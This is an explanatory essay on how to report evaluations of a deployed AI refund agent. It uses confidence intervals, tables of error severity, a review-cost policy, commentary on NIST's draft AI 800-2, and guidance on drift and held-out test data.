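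The success rate needs an interval, or the manager may mistake a drop from 79 to 77 percent for a decline. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent. The report must also explain what the interval covers. The refund agent's interval of 74 to 84 percent is for December's requests, so it doesn't account for a new refund policy or a new type of fraud.

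An average also hides which mistakes were serious. Steunebrink (2026) argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* that agent benchmarks should produce diagnostic results, not just an overall average. Princeton researchers found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench for every model they tested. A wrong refund can range from a few cents to a few hundred dollars. Suppose the shop's auditors sort the ten wrong refunds they found among the 100 passes.

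| Mistake | Severity | Found in 100 passes | Estimate for all 860 passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount wrong by less than $5 | Low | 4 | 34 | 13 to 85 |
| Refund that the policy ruled out | Medium | 5 | 43 | 19 to 96 |
| Refund larger than the order's price | High | 1 | 9 | 2 to 47 |
| All wrong refunds | | 10 | 86 | 47 to 150 |

The estimate for the most serious mistake is the least precise relative to its size, because it is based on a single case. Software could compare every refund with the order's price and replace that estimate with an exact count.

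The report should also state the money and working time spent on the agent's work. Suppose clerks reviewed the 140 requests that failed the check, at five minutes each, and repaired the roughly 126 that had really gone wrong, at 20 minutes each, for a total of about 54 hours. The audit took another 25 hours, at ten minutes a case, and the tokens cost $250. A report that gave only the token bill would leave out about 79 hours of people's time.

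Those hours tell the manager little without an estimate of how long clerks would have taken without the agent, and how well they would have done. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that only 39 percent of surveyed teams compared their agents with an alternative such as existing software or human work. Another 26 percent reported that no meaningful baseline existed. A shop that has made no comparison should say so in the report, because readers may otherwise assume that the agent did better than the clerks.

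The figures apply only to the agent the shop tested, so the report should identify the model, scaffold, prompts, settings, tools, refund policy and version of the check. If the vendor replaced the model on January 2, the manager shouldn't assume December's rate still holds. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. A vendor that audits its own agent has a reason to be lenient, so the manager may want someone else to repeat part of the audit.

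Finally, the report should list what nobody tested. If it doesn't mention a risk, readers tend to assume that somebody looked for it and found nothing.

### A second report on the same month

A report with these contents can still fit on a page:

> Clerks should keep reviewing every request that fails the automatic check, but they needn't review the rest. The payment software should start blocking refunds larger than the order's price. In December, the agent took 1,000 of the shop's 1,040 refund requests and handled about 79 percent correctly (95 percent interval 74 to 84), meaning that the right customer got the right amount or a proper refusal. The interval accounts for chance in which cases the auditors drew, but not for their mistakes or any change in the requests. About 86 customers whose requests passed the check probably got a wrong refund (interval 47 to 150), and auditors identified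 ten of them. Around nine of the 86 refunds were probably larger than the order's price (interval 2 to 47). Clerks spent 54 hours on requests that failed the check, auditors spent 25 hours, and tokens cost $250. Nobody has compared the agent with clerks on the same requests, or tested it on foreign currencies or deliberate attempts to trick it. Banks may still reverse some payments, so auditors will check the sample again on March 1. These figures apply to the model, scaffold and refund policy in use on December 31. The shop's own staff carried out the audit without seeing the check's verdicts. The appendix gives version numbers and the result for every audited case.

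The recommendation follows from the shop's costs. A review costs $4 and a mistake costs $20, so a review is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 80 percent. The audit estimates that chance at 90 percent for requests that pass the check and 10 percent for those that fail.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Mistakes left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | 212 | $4,240 |
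| Review everything | $4,000 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Review requests that fail the check | $560 | 86 | $2,280 |

Reviewing the passes as well would save money only if more than 20 percent of them were wrong. The interval for the share of wrong passes is 5.5 to 17.4 percent, so the recommendation holds throughout. The overall success rate couldn't have shown whether the extra review would save money, because its interval of 74 to 84 percent includes the 80 percent threshold.

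However, the recommendation depends on how much a mistake costs. Reviewing everything becomes cheaper if the average wrong refund costs more than $40, or more than $23 if the true number of wrong refunds is at the top of its interval. If the nine large overpayments cost $400 each and the other 77 mistakes cost $20 each, the average is about $60. The report therefore also recommends blocking refunds above the order's price, which the manager would have had no reason to ask for without the severity figures.

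### What NIST AI 800-2 asks of evaluators

Official guidance includes many of the same recommendations. The best-known American document is NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, including those that deploy AI.

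The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and not treat a score as an absolute measure (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). It also recommends limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure. For example, an evaluator could report that "the agent passed 86 percent of simulated refund requests under the December policy," but not that "the agent is 86 percent accurate at customer service."

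According to Princeton's comment on NIST's draft, the draft also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual test items alongside the totals, and to release transcripts. Princeton wants NIST to recommend that they also report worst cases, the severity of failures and how results vary between runs. Princeton also wants claims to depend on whether a person stays involved, since an agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be good enough to assist a clerk but not to replace one.

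NIST doesn't appear to have finalized AI 800-2. It published the initial draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the initial draft. The network brings together government bodies from nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union, so it would probably have cited a final version if there were one.

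AI 800-2 covers benchmarks, so an operator with an agent already at work needs other guidance too. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released as a draft in August, is closer to the shop's problem because it deals with real-world impact and outcomes. In November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until February 22. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) All three are drafts, but an operator can already use them as checklists.

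### Why intervals are easier to read than standard errors

AI 800-2 allows either confidence intervals or standard errors, but a manager is more likely to misread a standard error. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo explains that a bar extending one standard error either side of an estimate has only about a 68 percent chance of capturing the true value. Yet people treat the bar as close to certain to contain that value.

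Suppose the shop audits a new version of its agent and estimates a success rate of 85 percent, compared with 79 percent for the old version, each with a standard error of 2.6 points. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Bars of one standard error make the improvement look more certain than that, because they run from 76.4 to 81.6 and from 82.4 to 87.6 and don't overlap. The 95 percent intervals, which run from about 74 to 84 and from 80 to 90, give a better impression of the uncertainty.

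Two agents can differ significantly even if their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, though many readers assume otherwise. When two such intervals just touch, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.6 percent of the time. A report that compares two agents should therefore give an interval for the difference. Here the difference is 6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13.

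The report should label whichever measure of uncertainty it uses. Arawjo found that AI developers often publish error bars without explaining what the bars represent, and cites a finding that only 16 percent of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical tests. A short note is enough, such as the one on the main chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which identifies the bars as 95 percent confidence intervals.

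The sharp ends of a bar can also mislead readers, who may treat values just inside them as plausible and values just outside as impossible. Arawjo suggests a bar that is solid across the 95 percent interval and fades out through the 99 and 99.9 percent intervals. A manager who doesn't like charts may prefer a sentence such as "between about 160 and 260 of December's 1,000 requests probably went wrong".

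### Uncertainty that has no number

No formula can give an interval for a payment the bank might reverse next month, or for a kind of request the agent has never handled. The report can still include a calculation of how much such cases could matter.

Suppose 20 of December's refunds haven't settled when the report is due. If all 20 bounce, and auditors would otherwise have judged them correct, the success rate will fall from 78.8 to 76.8 percent. The report should give that worst case and the date when somebody will know more. This is more useful than a warning that "some effects may be delayed", because the manager can see that the delay barely affects the decision.

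The same method works for unfamiliar tasks. If the agent had also taken the 40 requests in foreign currencies, its success rate over all 1,040 requests would have been between 75.8 percent, if it got all 40 wrong, and 79.6 percent, if it got them all right. This range isn't a confidence interval, and no value in it is more likely than any other. It also obscures the uncertainty for those 40 customers, since the agent's success rate on their requests could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The evidence supports testing the agent on foreign currencies in a simulator, but not letting it serve those customers yet.

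A report should also distinguish harms that someone looked for and didn't find from those nobody checked for. "Software searched all 1,000 logs for card numbers sent to customers and found none" is evidence that none were sent, while "No leaks reported" may only mean that the shop has no way to detect leaks.

An evaluator can give a view on a question the data can't settle, as long as the report presents it as judgment. METR did this in its assessment of Anthropic, when it followed its statistical interval with a wider range of speedups that wouldn't have surprised it.

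### Reports over time

A trend in monthly success rates is meaningful only if the agent, the requests and the grading stay the same, which they rarely do.

If the vendor changes the model halfway through January, the shop should report the two halves separately. It should also audit the new version, because the old check may miss new kinds of mistakes. Replaying the same stored requests through both versions in a simulator would show more precisely which is better. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same in any comparison. If the shop has to improve its check, it can run the old and new checks on the same month of requests to see how much of any change in the results comes from the grading.

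An agent's success rate can fall because the mix of requests has changed, even if the agent hasn't. Suppose the agent handles 90 percent of simple requests correctly and 60 percent of complicated ones. In December, 63 percent of requests were simple, so its overall success rate was 79 percent. If only 40 percent are simple in January, the rate falls to 72 percent. The shop should report the 72 percent, because that is the service its customers received. It should also report that the rate would have been 79 percent with December's mix of requests, so that nobody wastes time looking for a fault in the agent.

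Frequent audits also produce false alarms. If the shop tests for a change every month and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. It could demand stronger evidence, or confirm an alarm with a second sample before acting. Audits of this size will also miss many real changes. The difference between two monthly rates has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the shop usually wouldn't notice a fall from 79 to 75 percent. Combining three months of audits would help if the agent and its work stayed much the same.

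Measures also become less reliable when people optimize for them. ISED recommends that evaluators withhold part of a test set and use it as a control, because developers may train on anything public. NIST launched a testing programme in July that follows this approach. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the programme grades models on exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* contrasts the programme with public benchmarks, whose data models may be exposed to before testing.

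The shop can do the same on a small scale, for example by giving the vendor half of its stored test cases and keeping the other half private. If the agent's score rises from 79 to 90 percent on the shared cases but stays at 79 on the private ones, the vendor has tuned it to the test. The shop should also replace some cases every quarter with recent requests, keeping enough of the old ones to compare results over time. The random audit of live work is harder to game, because nobody knows which requests the auditors will choose until the agent has finished them. The shop loses that protection if it sends the audited cases to the vendor for training and then tests the next version on them.

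### Unread caveats and expensive audits

A busy manager may read "79 percent" and skip everything else, so the report should be short but still include the uncertainty. A caveat that could change the decision belongs in the recommendation. In the second report, a manager who reads only the first paragraph still learns which requests clerks should review and which refunds the software should block. Version numbers and individual results can go in an appendix, and ISED similarly suggests different levels of detail for different audiences. Experiments that Arawjo cites found that people drew more accurate conclusions from the fading bars than from ordinary ones, but they don't show that a manager will make better decisions about an agent.

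The more serious objection is the effort involved. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, acknowledges that a useful evaluation "takes real work", including checking that the results support the claims. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 75 percent of the teams in its case studies did without a formal test set and relied on methods such as user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.

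The audit of 150 cases is worth its price to the shop. It took 25 hours and cost $1,200 at the reviewers' rate of $48 an hour. If the shop would otherwise have reviewed every case, the recommended policy saves $1,720 a month, so the audit pays for itself in the first month. If the shop would have reviewed only the failures, the audit saved no money that month, but it did uncover the overpayments.

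Later audits can be smaller. Reviewing 30 passing requests a month would take five hours and cost $240. If 9 of the 90 requests reviewed in a quarter were wrong, the interval for the error rate would run from about 5 to 18 percent, still below the 20 percent at which reviewing everything becomes cheaper. The shop should return to the larger audit after any change to the model, the policy or the check.

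ISED recommends that disclosure be proportionate to a system's impact and risk, and the same principle can guide the size of the audit.

| Agent's work | Audit | Conclusion if auditors find no serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of internal meetings | 30 random cases a quarter | Probably fewer than 10% contain one |
| Small refunds | 90 random cases a quarter | Probably fewer than about 3% contain one |
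| Payments over $10,000 | Every case, before the money leaves | Any that remain are ones the reviewers missed |

Auditors can also make better use of a fixed budget by concentrating on the cases where mistakes cost most. Suppose 60 of the shop's 860 passing refunds were for more than $200. Auditors could check all 60 and a random 40 of the other 800, which takes the same time as checking 100 at random. They would then know how many of the large refunds were wrong, barring their own errors. To estimate the overall success rate, they would have to count each of the 40 smaller refunds 20 times and each large one once. Otherwise, the large refunds would account for 60 percent of the estimate, although they were only 7 percent of the 860 refunds.
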